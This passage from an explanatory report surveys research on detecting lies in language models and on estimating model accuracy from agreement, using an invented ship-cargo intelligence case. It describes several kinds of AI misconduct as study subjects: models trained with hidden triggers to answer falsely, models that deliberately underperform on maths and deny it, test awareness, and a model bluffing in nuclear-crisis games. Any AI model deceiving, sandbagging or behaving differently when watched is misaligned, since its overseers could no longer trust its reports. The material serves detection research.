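Each model answered under five sets of instructions. One was neutral, and another asked for a persuasive correct answer. The other three asked for a false answer delivered plainly, in an honest-seeming way, or in an honest-seeming way with maximum certainty.

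GPT-5 Nano then judged whether each response was deceptive. Its input included the question, the model's reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, but not the reported belief or commitment. A response counted as deceptive only if there was evidence of an attempt to mislead someone, so ordinary mistakes didn't qualify.

Under the neutral instructions, deception was almost absent on ThoughtCrime. On DeceptionBench, GPT-5 Nano flagged 47% of Qwen's responses as deceptive, 57% of GLM's and 11% of GPT-OSS's. On MASK, it flagged 27%, 22% and 8%. Nobody had asked for a false answer in these cases, although many of the scenarios encouraged one.

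In one scenario, the model plays a salesperson who wants customers to think counterfeit luxury goods are authentic. Qwen suggested describing the goods' luxurious look without naming a brand. It gave this answer a commitment of 0.75 and a belief of 0.05.

The averages show a similar pattern under neutral instructions:

| Model and benchmark | Belief, deceptive | Belief, other | Commitment, deceptive | Commitment, other | AUROC of low belief |
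|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, DeceptionBench | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Qwen, MASK | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| GLM, DeceptionBench | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| GLM, MASK | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.83 |

Belief fell much further than commitment in the deceptive responses, so the gap (commitment minus belief) was positive for them and negative for the other responses. But low belief alone detected deception better than the gap in all four comparisons. Low commitment was worse, with AUROCs from 0.56 to 0.73. A tester who can ask only one question should therefore ask how likely the answer is to be true.

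GPT-OSS was an exception: low belief had an AUROC of only 0.60 on DeceptionBench and 0.68 on MASK, though these datasets included just 27 and 24 deceptive responses from the model. Asad and colleagues report AUROCs of up to 0.99 when they pooled all five sets of instructions. That figure is less useful, because a detector can score well on the pooled data by recognising when the model was told to give a false answer.

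Commitment was easy to raise. When the researchers told Qwen to express maximum certainty in its false answers to ThoughtCrime, its average commitment rose from 0.44 to 0.85, while its belief only fell from 0.07 to 0.05. They also trained a copy of Qwen on about 22,000 examples of choosing the unethical option that didn't mention confidence. In DeceptionBench scenarios where both the original and the copy were deceptive, the share of responses with a commitment of at least 0.85 was 5% for the original and 40% for the copy, again with almost no change in belief.

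Commitment also seems to matter to readers. Volunteers compared pairs of deceptive responses without seeing either score and picked the response in each pair that was more likely to influence their own thinking. In 37 of 47 cases, they chose the one with the higher commitment. However, each pair had one response from the ordinary Qwen and one from the retrained copy, so other differences between the two versions may have affected the choice.

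### Asking again in a fresh session

Asad and colleagues asked for belief and commitment in the same response as the answer. A model told to give a false answer might report low belief simply because its instructions said the answer should be false.

The researchers showed each model its own answer in a fresh session, with the original question but without the instructions, reasoning or earlier scores. Under neutral instructions, Qwen and GLM gave their deceptive answers an average belief of 0.16 to 0.56, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for their other answers. The models' low belief in their deceptive answers therefore didn't depend on the original session.

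The original session still had some influence. On DeceptionBench and MASK, removing the order to give a false answer usually raised belief in the deceptive answers by 0.06 to 0.16. Belief in some of Qwen's answers that GPT-5 Nano hadn't flagged rose much more. The fresh session is better for intelligence work because it's closer to the position of a colleague who reviews the report without knowing what the commander wanted.

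### Low belief has other causes

A model can also report low belief in an honest guess. If it answers "centrifuge part, but I'm unsure" and gives that guess a 30% probability, the answer isn't deceptive. A firm statement with low reported belief is more suspicious, although a model that often omits hedges may produce one without trying to mislead.

Asad and colleagues labelled deception in a way that makes this problem harder to assess. GPT-5 Nano did the labelling with access to the reference answer, and its instructions ruled out deception for nearly all answers that matched it. The responses labelled deceptive were therefore mostly false, while many of the others were true. Low reported belief may have predicted the labels well partly because models can often recognise their own false answers, whatever caused them. An analyst can collect reported beliefs without knowing the truth, but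 the AUROCs from 0.72 to 0.88 come from tests that used reference answers.

The labels are also uncertain. GPT-5 Nano's labels matched human judgements well, but on a sample of 600 responses they agreed with 82% of Claude Sonnet 5's labels and only 70% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's. Some answers in DeceptionBench are also advice, like the one about the counterfeit goods, and it isn't clear what a model means when it calls a sales strategy factually incorrect. It may be expressing disapproval, which would still help to find unethical answers but would reveal little about factual lies, such as those about a ship's cargo.

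### False answers with high reported belief

A model trained to give false answers may not report what it believes. Asad and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely whenever the message contained a trigger: a woman's name, an informal greeting or a morning timestamp. Without the trigger, the models answered normally. Of twelve combinations of model and trigger, six worked well enough to analyse.

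Qwen2.5-72B answered 97% of questions correctly when the message didn't contain a woman's name and 6% when it did. Its average belief was 0.89 for the correct answers and 0.87 for the false ones, so low belief barely distinguished the false answers from the correct ones (AUROC 0.53). With the same trigger, Gemma 3 27B's average belief in its false answers was 0.84. In the other four combinations, average belief in the false answers was between 0.45 and 0.60, and low belief identified them fairly well (AUROC 0.80 to 0.85).

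These false answers may not have been lies. The models' reasoning usually treated them as correct, and Asad and colleagues suggest that training had changed what the models reported as true. Either way, a false identification of item 14 with a reported belief of 0.87 would pass this check.

### From unrelated questions to trained lies

Pacchiardi and colleagues (2023) built an early lie detector that followed a suspect answer with a fixed list of unrelated yes-or-no questions. They hoped that lying would affect a model's later answers in a way that telling the truth wouldn't. For each question, they recorded how much more probable "yes" was than "no", then trained a simple classifier to recognise the patterns that followed known lies. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) report in *Did you lie?* that the method had an AUROC of 0.76 on lies told in pursuit of a goal.

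Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, tested this method and three others:

- The Apollo probe is a classifier that reads the model's internal activity while it answers.
- The Did-You-Lie probe reads the internal activity while the model answers the question "did you lie in the last message?"
- A judge model, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the tested model's written reasoning and its answer.

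The researchers first used system prompts to instruct 31 models either to be honest or to lie about trivia. They kept only the questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models.

They then made 13 test models by training two versions of Qwen, each with 27 billion parameters, to hide something. One set of models acted on the belief that the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. Another set deliberately did badly on mathematics questions in English and denied doing so. After this training, no instruction to lie remained in the prompt.

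The results below are balanced accuracies, the average of the share of lies the detector catches and the share of honest answers it correctly labels as honest. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |

A detector with a score of 0.65 is little use for judging a single report. Suppose it catches 65% of lies and clears 65% of honest reports, and 5 in every 100 reports contain a lie. It will flag about 3 of those 5 and about 33 of the 95 honest reports, so only about one in eleven flagged reports will contain a lie.

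Training appears to have caused the drop for the Did-You-Lie probe, because the probe still scored 0.85 when the researchers used a prompt instead to produce the lies about gender. The other two detectors did badly even on the prompted lies, so they may not suit that kind of deception.

The judge model scored 0.82 on the trained lies, but this score overstates its ability. The judge reads the models' written reasoning, and the researchers had kept only training examples in which that reasoning revealed the hidden belief. They also hadn't told the models to conceal anything in their reasoning. They concluded that no current detector can support a confident claim about what a model believes, although detectors may help as part of a wider investigation.

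None of the four detectors relied on reported belief the way Asad and colleagues did, so these scores don't directly test that method. They do show that a detector's success at catching lies told on instruction is weak evidence that it will catch lies that come from training.

In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) got far more optimistic results by measuring how complex a model's internal activity is. Nyoma compared a model that had learned the right answers but gave wrong ones on a trigger with a model that had learned only the wrong answers. Both gave the same wrong answers, but complexity was more than twice as high in the first. In later tests, the measure picked out the lie in every pair of true and false answers. But those tests used small models and at most 40 facts each, and most of the lies came from direct instructions to play a role or win a game. Cooney and colleagues found that detectors can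 do well in such conditions and then fail on lies that models were trained to tell.

### Proving that a test model knows better

To test a lie detector, researchers need examples of lies, and a false statement is a lie only if the model believes otherwise. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model trained to say that the sky is green. It would give the same answer whether it still believed that the sky is blue, had come to believe that it is green, or had learned the sentence as a reflex.

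Proving that the model holds the hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can build tests only from lies that some method can already expose. The lies that matter most may be those that no method exposes. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of existing test models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. That makes both good and bad scores from earlier studies hard to interpret.

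Their own solution was to give the model tasks in which the belief would be useful. French adjectives and past participles often change with the speaker's gender. When a user asked for a translation of a first-person account of a trip to the bakery, a model that believed the user was a woman used the feminine forms "allée" and "contente". When asked directly, it denied having any information about the user's gender. On such tasks, which hadn't appeared in training, the models built on the newer version of Qwen acted on the hidden belief 78% of the time, and those built on the older version 60%.

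An analyst can borrow this idea for item 14. In one session, the model identifies the item. In others, it writes handling instructions for the port's crane crew, chooses a customs code and lists the spare parts a buyer would need. If the model reports a centrifuge part but treats the item as a water pump in all the other tasks, the report is unreliable. The model may have lied, or it may have read the manifest differently each time. Running each task several times can help distinguish these explanations. Consistent answers are weaker evidence than inconsistent ones, because a model can often complete such tasks without using what it believes about the item.

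### Plans, promises and bluffs

The claims that support a plan can be true or false, even though the plan itself can't. Suppose a commander tells the model they prefer to evacuate an embassy by road, and the model recommends the road as the safer option. In another session, with the same intelligence reports but no mention of the commander's preference, the model gives a convoy a 60% chance of arriving without casualties and an airlift an 85% chance. Its recommendation then contradicts its own estimates, regardless of which option is actually safer.

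When a model can act as well as advise, the tester can also compare what it says it will do with what it does. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, did this in simulated nuclear crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and then chose a public signal of what it intended to do and a private action, which could differ from the signal.

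The models did what they had announced about 70% of the time. Claude's and GPT-5.2's actions matched their signals in 72% to 75% of cases, and Gemini's in 50%. Claude's honesty depended on the stakes. Its actions matched its signals 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but 70% of its mid-level actions and 60% of its high-level ones were more aggressive than it had announced. In one game, it signalled nuclear posturing and then threatened a strategic nuclear strike.

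Deceiving an opponent in a game is different from deceiving the user. The rules allowed bluffing, and a leader who announced every move truthfully would have been easy to exploit. In its private notes, Claude also acknowledged that its actions didn't match its announcements and explained that it was escalating because its military position was catastrophic. If the user is the commander, it is more relevant to compare those private notes with the action. The simulations show that a model can use its announcements strategically when a task rewards it, but they don't measure how often a model misleads the people it works for.

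One of the games also shows how a tester comparing a model's words with its actions could mistake a simulated accident for a serious deception. In its last turn, GPT-5.2 announced an expanded nuclear campaign, but the recorded action was an all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to imitate accidents, and according to Payne's main account, GPT-5.2 had chosen the campaign it announced. A tester should therefore compare the announcement with the order the model gave, because the outcome may have other causes.

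In the simulation, a model chose its signal and its action in the same turn, so new information couldn't explain a mismatch between them. In a real operation, hours may pass between a plan and its execution. If a model signals that it will keep a convoy off a bridge and then sends it across, the tester should check whether new information, such as a report of a landslide on the other road, arrived in between.

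### Consistent liars and test awareness

A model that gives the same false answer under pressure and in the neutral session passes this check, and MASK's rules would count it as honest but inaccurate. The test models that Cooney and colleagues trained, for example, denied their hidden behaviour when asked directly, without any pressure. Indirect tasks are more promising than another direct question, but a careful enough model could give consistent answers there too. A developer might also train a model, deliberately or by accident, to report high belief in whatever it has asserted. Asad and colleagues didn't test models trained to manipulate these reports.

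A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, for example by being honest in the test and misleading in ordinary use. Ren and colleagues avoided prompts written by other models because names such as "ABC Company" and "John Doe" can reveal that a prompt is a test. "Country A" and "Ship X" could have the same effect in an intelligence exercise. Cooney and colleagues list test awareness among the main obstacles to any strong claim about what a model believes.

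An office can make the model less likely to suspect a test by using reports the model wrote during ordinary work. The model writes these under the office's real pressures, with no sign of a test. Later, in a new session, someone asks the model to rate individual claims from those reports, mixed with claims from other authors' reports, as part of a routine review. The model could still become suspicious during the review. If its written reasoning is available, the tester should look for remarks about being tested, although their absence doesn't prove that the model suspected nothing.

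Research on human suspects also suggests that consistency is a poor sign of honesty. The psychologists Pär Anders Granhag and Leif Strömwall proposed that liars try to repeat their earlier story, while truthful people reconstruct events from memory each time and so add, drop and change details. Experiments with repeated interviews have often found that liars are about as consistent as truthful people. Contradictions between a suspect's account and evidence the suspect doesn't know about tend to be more revealing, so some interviewers withhold that evidence until the suspect has committed to a story.

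Models are only partly comparable to suspects. A model in a new session can't remember what it said before, so it can't rehearse a story as a suspect can, although training may lead it to the same false story every time. Holding evidence back works with a model too. If the port has a weighing record for item 14, the analyst can leave the record out of the file, ask the model what the item is and how much it should weigh, and then compare the answer with the record.

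## Estimating accuracy from agreement between models

Asking several different models the same question can expose errors that one model repeats in every run. If the models agree, their answer seems more trustworthy. If they make mistakes independently, how often they agree is enough to calculate their accuracy. In practice, models often make the same mistakes, and their answers alone don't show how often.

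### The agreement formula

Suppose an office asks two models whether each of 1,000 manifests lists enrichment equipment, yes or no. The first model is right with probability p and the second with probability q. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so the models agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the agreement rate is

a = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

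Models with accuracies of 90% and 80% agree on 0.72 + 0.02 = 74% of the manifests. But the office can't work out the accuracies from the 74%, because accuracies of 98% and 75% give the same rate.

Adding a third model solves this problem. The formula can also be written as

2a − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

Three models make three pairs, which gives three equations for the three unknown accuracies. To find the first model's accuracy, the office multiplies the equations for the two pairs that include it and divides by the equation for the pair that doesn't:

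(2p − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

Here a₁₂ is the agreement rate of the first and second models, and so on. If the rates are 74%, 66% and 62%, the right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. So 2p − 1 is 0.8, and the first model is 90% accurate. The same calculation gives 80% and 70% for the other two.

Now suppose the three models are equally good and every pair agrees 82% of the time. The right-hand side is again 0.64, so 2p − 1 is either 0.8 or −0.8. Each model is therefore either 90% or 10% accurate, since both accuracies produce the same rate of agreement. To choose 90%, the office has to assume that the models do better than chance. That is usually reasonable, but it may not be if smugglers wrote the manifests to mislead readers.

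### The same agreement with half the accuracy

The assumption of independent errors is much harder to defend. Suppose the three models share the same wrong answer on 40% of the manifests, perhaps because they all misread the same trade names. On the rest, each is independently right 81.6% of the time. The agreement rate of each pair is

0.4 + 0.6 × (0.816² + 0.184²) ≈ 0.82

The formula would still put their accuracy at 90%, but it is really 0.6 × 81.6%, or about 49%.

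| Share of manifests with the same wrong answer | Accuracy on the rest | Agreement of each pair | True accuracy | Accuracy when all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0% | 82% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 87.1% | 82% | 70% | 72% |
| 40% | 81.6% | 82% | 49% | 45% |

No method that uses only agreement can tell these cases apart. For yes-or-no answers, the pairwise rates determine how often all three models agree, which is 73% in every row. Assuming that the models beat chance would rule out the last row but not the one above it.

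The last column matters most to someone who has a single answer that all the models agree on. That answer could be almost certainly right or probably wrong, depending on how many errors the models share.

### From medical records to language models

The idea of estimating observers' error rates without knowing the right answers comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, did this for people who record facts about patients. They used the EM (expectation–maximisation) algorithm, which starts with a rough guess at each true answer, such as the majority view. It scores each observer against those guesses, then improves the guesses by giving more weight to the observers who scored well. It repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing.

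For yes-or-no questions, if observers make independent errors and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the best weight for the vote of an observer with accuracy p is ln[p/(1 − p)]. An observer who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one 90% observer can outvote five 60% observers.

In 2014, Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, tried to relax the assumption of independence. They wrote agreement in terms of errors:

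a = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂

where e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates and e₁₂ is the rate at which both models are wrong on the same question. This equation holds whether or not the errors are independent. The trouble is that three models have seven unknown error rates (one for each model, one for each pair and one for all three together) but only four agreement rates. Infinitely many solutions fit, so the researchers chose the one in which the errors were as close to independent as possible.

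They tested this on four programs that decided whether a phrase belonged to a category, such as whether "Monongahela" is a river. Each program used different evidence: the phrase's spelling, or the adjectives, verbs or longer phrases that appeared with it. The estimated error rates were within half a percentage point of the true ones on average, and the method ranked the four programs correctly in all 15 categories. When they assumed that three of the programs were fully independent, the estimates were off by 2.8 points on average, and some were impossible.

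An error of a few percentage points in the estimate matters more when error rates are low. Suppose three programs are each wrong 5% of the time, and each pair is wrong together 2.3% of the time, about nine times as often as independence predicts. The programs in the experiment were roughly that dependent. The formula that assumes independence would estimate each error rate at 2.8%, which is only about two points too low but not much more than half the true rate.

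Choosing the solution in which the models' errors are closest to independent also doesn't solve the problem in the manifest example. An accuracy of 90% with independent errors fits the 82% agreement exactly, so Platanios and colleagues' method would give 90% even if the true accuracy were 49%.

Two later papers, also called *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, extended the method. Platanios, Dubey and Mitchell (2016) used a Bayesian model, and the 2017 paper added logical rules that link different questions. For example, if a program classifies an item as a centrifuge rotor but not as industrial machinery, one of those answers must be wrong, whatever the other programs output.

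Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) applied a simplified Dawid–Skene model to nine small language models in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*. On 1,560 questions, a simple majority vote was right 63.0% of the time and the best single model 75.0%. Weights estimated from agreement, applied to eight sampled answers from each model, raised accuracy to 76.9%. Weights based on known answers gave 76.2%, so knowing the answers had no detectable benefit for deciding which models to trust.

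The method was far worse at estimating how likely its chosen answers were to be right. Its average confidence in them was 99.1%, but only 76.9% were right. The nine models agreed on wrong answers more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and the method counted that agreement as evidence that the answers were right.

Repeated runs of one model are an even poorer substitute for independent observers. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, fitted a standard statistical model that assumes runs are independent, and it underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings they tried. Adding one parameter for the correlation between runs made the estimated ranges much more reliable.

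### Alarms that need no answer key

Disagreement supports firmer conclusions than agreement does. If two models disagree on 30 of 100 manifests, at least one of them is wrong each time, so together they have made at least 30 errors. At least one model has therefore made 15 or more, which puts its accuracy at 85% or less. An office that requires 90% accuracy from both models knows, without checking any crates, that at least one has failed.

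If two models disagree on only 10 of 100 manifests, both might be 95% accurate, or both might be 5% accurate and give the same wrong answer on each of the other 90.

In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) turned this reasoning into a general alarm. A program checks, for each possible make-up of the answer key, whether all the judges could have reached the required accuracy. The alarm goes off if they could not have done so for any make-up.

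The paper's example uses 25 comparisons of chatbot answers. GPT-4 and a group of human graders each had to say whether the first answer was better, the second was better, or the two were tied:

| Grader | First better | Second better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 | 18 | 3 |
| Human graders | 5 | 10 | 10 |

Suppose each grader must correctly label at least 70% of the comparisons in each category. GPT-4 chose "first better" only 4 times, so if it met this standard, the answer key can contain at most 5 such comparisons (4/0.7, rounded down). By the same reasoning, GPT-4's 3 ties allow at most 4 ties in the key, and the human graders' 10 choices of "second better" allow at most 14. These limits add up to 23 comparisons, but there were 25, so at least one grader must have scored below 70% in at least one category.

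Corrada-Emmanuel reports that any requirement above 46% would set off this alarm, but that threshold is too low. If the first answer was better in 6 comparisons, the second was better in 15 and 4 were ties, both graders could get at least two thirds of every category right and still produce the totals in the table.

This kind of alarm has no false positives when the calculation is correct, as Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) explains in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*. But it can't show which judge failed. It also assumes that every question has a right answer, which may not be true of a question such as which of two evacuation plans is better. Comparing the judges' answers question by question can reveal disagreement that totals hide. For example, two judges might each choose the first answer ten times but never for the same comparison.

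No version of the alarm can certify that the judges are good, even if they agree on everything.

Consistency checks can expose some of the errors that agreement between models hides. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) asked models about pairs of claims, one claim at a time, where exactly one claim in each pair was true. For an item on a ship, the claims might be "item 14 weighs more than 50 kg" and "item 14 weighs 50 kg or less". If two models each accept both claims, we know they share an error even if we don't know the item's weight.

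Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true claim. The check proves that the models share an error in those 6 pairs. In the other 4, at least one model rejects the true claim. Gorbett and colleagues proved that when both models accept only the false claim, their answers look exactly like agreement on the truth, so no analysis of the answers can reveal the error without extra assumptions.

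The researchers tested 15 models with downloadable weights. On three of their question sets, typically 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. The check could prove only that at least 2% to 11% of these claims were false.

### How often models share errors

The largest study of shared errors is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). It used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM (71 models) and one run by Hugging Face (349 models). When two models on HELM were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had chosen at random. On Hugging Face, which had more options per question, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% at random. The more accurate two models were, the more similar their errors were, even when the models came from different companies.

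Tan and colleagues reported a much lower figure. Only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors were ones that Llama 3.1 70B also made in every run.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that all the models on a panel agreed on a wrong answer to only 6 of 198 science problems. Four of the six were genuine shared errors, in which the models all adopted the same misleading convention or assumption.

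These studies divide by different totals and count different things as shared errors:

| Source | Questions included | What counts as shared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, HELM | Both models were wrong | Same wrong option | 60% |
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face | Both models were wrong | Same wrong option | 42% |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | Models were wrong | Same wrong option | 87% |
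| Tan and colleagues | The first model was wrong in every run | The second model makes the same error in every run | 9.6% |
| *LLMs as a Jury* | All problems | The whole panel gives the same wrong answer | 3% |

The same pair of models could produce both a 60% and a 10% result. Suppose the first model repeats a wrong answer on each of 100 questions, and the second model gets 60 of them right. On 24 of the other 40, the second model gives the same wrong answer as the first, but it repeats that answer in every run on only 10. Kim and colleagues would count 24 out of the 40 questions both models got wrong, or 60%, while Tan and colleagues would count 10 out of all 100, or 10%.

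How often two models give the same wrong answer also depends on the type of question. Two models that are both wrong must agree on a yes-or-no question, will often agree when there are four options, and can differ in many ways when they write the answer themselves. Tan and colleagues' 9.6% also comes from a single pair of models, the second of which was five times the size of the first and probably more accurate.

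None of these figures directly measures what the analyst wants to know, which is how often a second model would confirm the first one's mistake. In the invented example, a second model asked once would confirm more than 10 of the 100 errors, perhaps about 24. The 9.6% figure is therefore too optimistic for an office that treats any matching answer as confirmation.

### Choosing a second model

Getting a second opinion from a different company's model may have only a small benefit. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more errors, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that models acting as judges were about as correlated across companies as within them.

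Gorbett and colleagues explain why reducing the correlation may not help much. If two models accept false claims at rates e₁ and e₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, they both accept the same false claim at a rate of

e₁e₂ + ρ√[e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)]

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is 0.36. They then both accept the same 9.8% of false claims. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this overlap to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing one model with another that accepts only 10% of false claims lowers it to 6.3%.

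The correlations in this example come from one of their experiments, which read the models' internal activity. The average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% for same-family pairs to 8.9% for different-family pairs. With another way of reading the activity, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

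Tan and colleagues' results also suggest that the second model's capability matters more than whether it comes from a different model family. They used other models' internal activity to help find Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on science questions. Qwen2.5-7B's own activity gave an AUROC of 0.83. Adding activity from a much larger Llama model raised it to 0.88, and the best combination with a much larger Qwen model reached 0.87. Adding small models from the two families gave 0.85 and 0.84.

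Adding more models doesn't solve the problem either. Gorbett and colleagues cite Kohli (2026), who found that nine leading models acting as judges provided only about two votes' worth of independent information. In the study of Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right less often than the best single model (84.3% versus 90.5%), even though at least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time.

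An office might instead treat its best model's answers as the answer key and grade the others against them. Kim and colleagues found that this makes weaker models look better than they are, because any error they share with the best model counts as correct. This method also penalises any model that correctly answers a question the best model gets wrong.

Giving the models different evidence may do more to make their errors independent. A misleading trade name could fool every model that reads the manifest, whichever company built it. An analyst could give one model the manifest and another the weighing record and port photographs, with the trade name removed. If both identify item 14 as a centrifuge part, the trade name can't have misled them both. The second model has less evidence, though, so it may be wrong more often for other reasons.

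### The same problem inside one model

Researchers have also looked for truth in consistent patterns inside a single model. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns and colleagues (2022) turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no". They recorded the model's internal activity for both, then trained a probe to turn this activity into a probability. They gave the probe no correct answers. Instead, they trained it to make this quantity as small as possible:

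[P(yes) − (1 − P(no))]² + [the smaller of P(yes) and P(no)]²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 100%. The second stops the probe from scoring well by giving every answer 50%. If the probe gives "yes" 90% and "no" 20%, the terms are 0.01 and 0.04, which add up to 0.05.

Across six models and ten sets of questions, this method was 4% more accurate on average than asking the models directly. It stayed accurate even when prompts encouraged the models to give wrong answers. But like the agreement formula, it can't tell truth from its exact opposite, because swapping the two probabilities leaves the total unchanged. You need some other way to decide which side means "true".

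Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) raised a more serious objection in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*. They proved that any way of sorting questions into two groups can satisfy the condition perfectly. For example, a probe could give "yes" 100% and "no" 0% whenever the ship's name begins with M, and the reverse for every other ship. Both terms are then zero, although the probe's answers don't depend on the cargo.

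The proof shows that such probes are possible in principle, but a simple probe can only find features that stand out in the model's activity. The researchers therefore also ran experiments. They randomly added either "banana" or "shed" to questions about whether a film review was positive. The probes often learned to detect which word had been added instead of the reviewer's opinion. When the text included the view of a character called Alice, many probes learned to predict what Alice thought. In an intelligence file, a commander's stated view could have the same effect.

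Laurito and colleagues (2024) proposed a partial remedy in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. They group examples with similar internal activity and adjust each group separately, which removes much of the effect of a distracting feature such as the added word. Probes then found the intended answer more easily. But they acknowledge that the method doesn't separate what the model knows from what it represents a character as knowing.

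Training probes with correct answers avoids choosing the wrong feature, but it doesn't prevent shared errors. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, probes trained this way reduced the share of false claims that two models both accepted from 13% to 9%. The reduction came from greater accuracy, and the probes' errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' ordinary answers. Because the researchers trained the probes on both claims in each pair, the probes seldom contradicted themselves. When they were wrong, they often accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so a consistency check would miss these errors.

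## Combining the checks and reporting the result

To combine the checks, an office decides in advance which claims to test, which results would count as warnings, and how to respond to each warning. The example and all its numbers are invented.

A ship is heading for a port under sanctions and may refuel at a friendly port on the way. A model read the manifest and two intercepted messages, then drafted this assessment: "Item 14 is almost certainly a centrifuge part. The ship will probably dock by Friday. We recommend boarding." The commander can board the ship at sea tonight, or wait and have customs officers search it if it stops for fuel.

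### Before the first run

The recommendation to board rests on three claims that the office can test:

- Item 14 is a part made for an enrichment centrifuge.
- The ship will dock at the sanctioned port by midnight on Friday.
- Boarding tonight gives a better chance of recovering item 14 than waiting does.

The office then chooses the checks, the number of runs and the thresholds. A check raises a flag when its result crosses the threshold.

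| Check | What the office asks | Runs | Flag if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | What is item 14? | 20 | Fewer than 18 answers agree |
| Rewording | The same, in two other wordings | 40 | Either wording changes the answers significantly, allowing for two comparisons |
| Linked estimates | Four linked questions about when the ship will dock | 40 | The averages break a rule by more than 5 points |
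| Stated confidence | How likely is the draft's claim about item 14? | 20 | The average is below 85%, which is 10 points under "almost certain" |
| Reported belief | The same 20 runs | – | The average is below 50% |
| Opinion swap | How likely is a centrifuge part, for a neutral, a suspicious and a doubtful user? | 60 | The shift is over 10 points and clearly not chance |
| Second model | What is item 14, judging by the port's weighing record and photographs? | 20 | Its most common answer is different |
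| Options | How likely is recovery if we board, and if we wait? | 20 | The estimates contradict the recommendation |

That makes 220 runs. The office also writes down its response to each pattern while nobody knows which one will turn up:

| Pattern | Response |
|---|---|
| Answers about item 14 vary | Withdraw the identification until a person has read the manifest |
| Answers are stable, but the second model disagrees | Find the document or phrase that causes the difference |
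| Linked estimates conflict | Read the reasoning behind them and report the range |
| Stated confidence is too high | Use the term that fits the lower figure |
| Reported belief is below 50% | Withdraw the claim and review whatever else the model wrote under the same instructions |
| The estimate follows the user's opinion | Use only the neutral version |
| The options contradict the recommendation | Remove the recommendation |
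| No flags | Report the result and state what the checks can't detect |

Whatever the results are, a person has to find support for the identification in the source documents before anyone boards the ship. In the real incident that Lillis and Cohen reported, officials did this only after the aircraft had taken off.

Two people sort the answers blind, as before, and enter their results before anyone discusses the case. If they hear that the commander wants to board, they may read an answer such as "rotating assembly" as a centrifuge part. The record should include the model's version, the date, the prompts, the documents and every run. If it leaves out failed attempts, an analyst could repeat a check unnoticed until it passes.

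### The results

| Check | Invented result | Flag? |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | "Centrifuge part" in 20 of 20 runs | No |
| Rewording | "Centrifuge part" in 20 of 20 and 19 of 20 | No |
| Linked estimates | Docks by Friday 70%, first docks at the weekend 12%, doesn't dock by Sunday 20%, docks by Sunday 81% | No |
| Stated confidence | 72% on average, against "almost certainly" in the draft | Yes |
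| Reported belief | 72% on average | No |
| Opinion swap | Neutral 74%, suspicious 79%, doubtful 62% | Yes |
| Second model | "Water pump" in 14 of 20 runs, "centrifuge part" in 6 | Yes |
| Options | Recovery 90% if the navy boards, 40% if it waits | No |

The model labeled item 14 a centrifuge part in 59 of 60 runs, so an office that had only repeated and reworded the question would have found that consistency reassuring.

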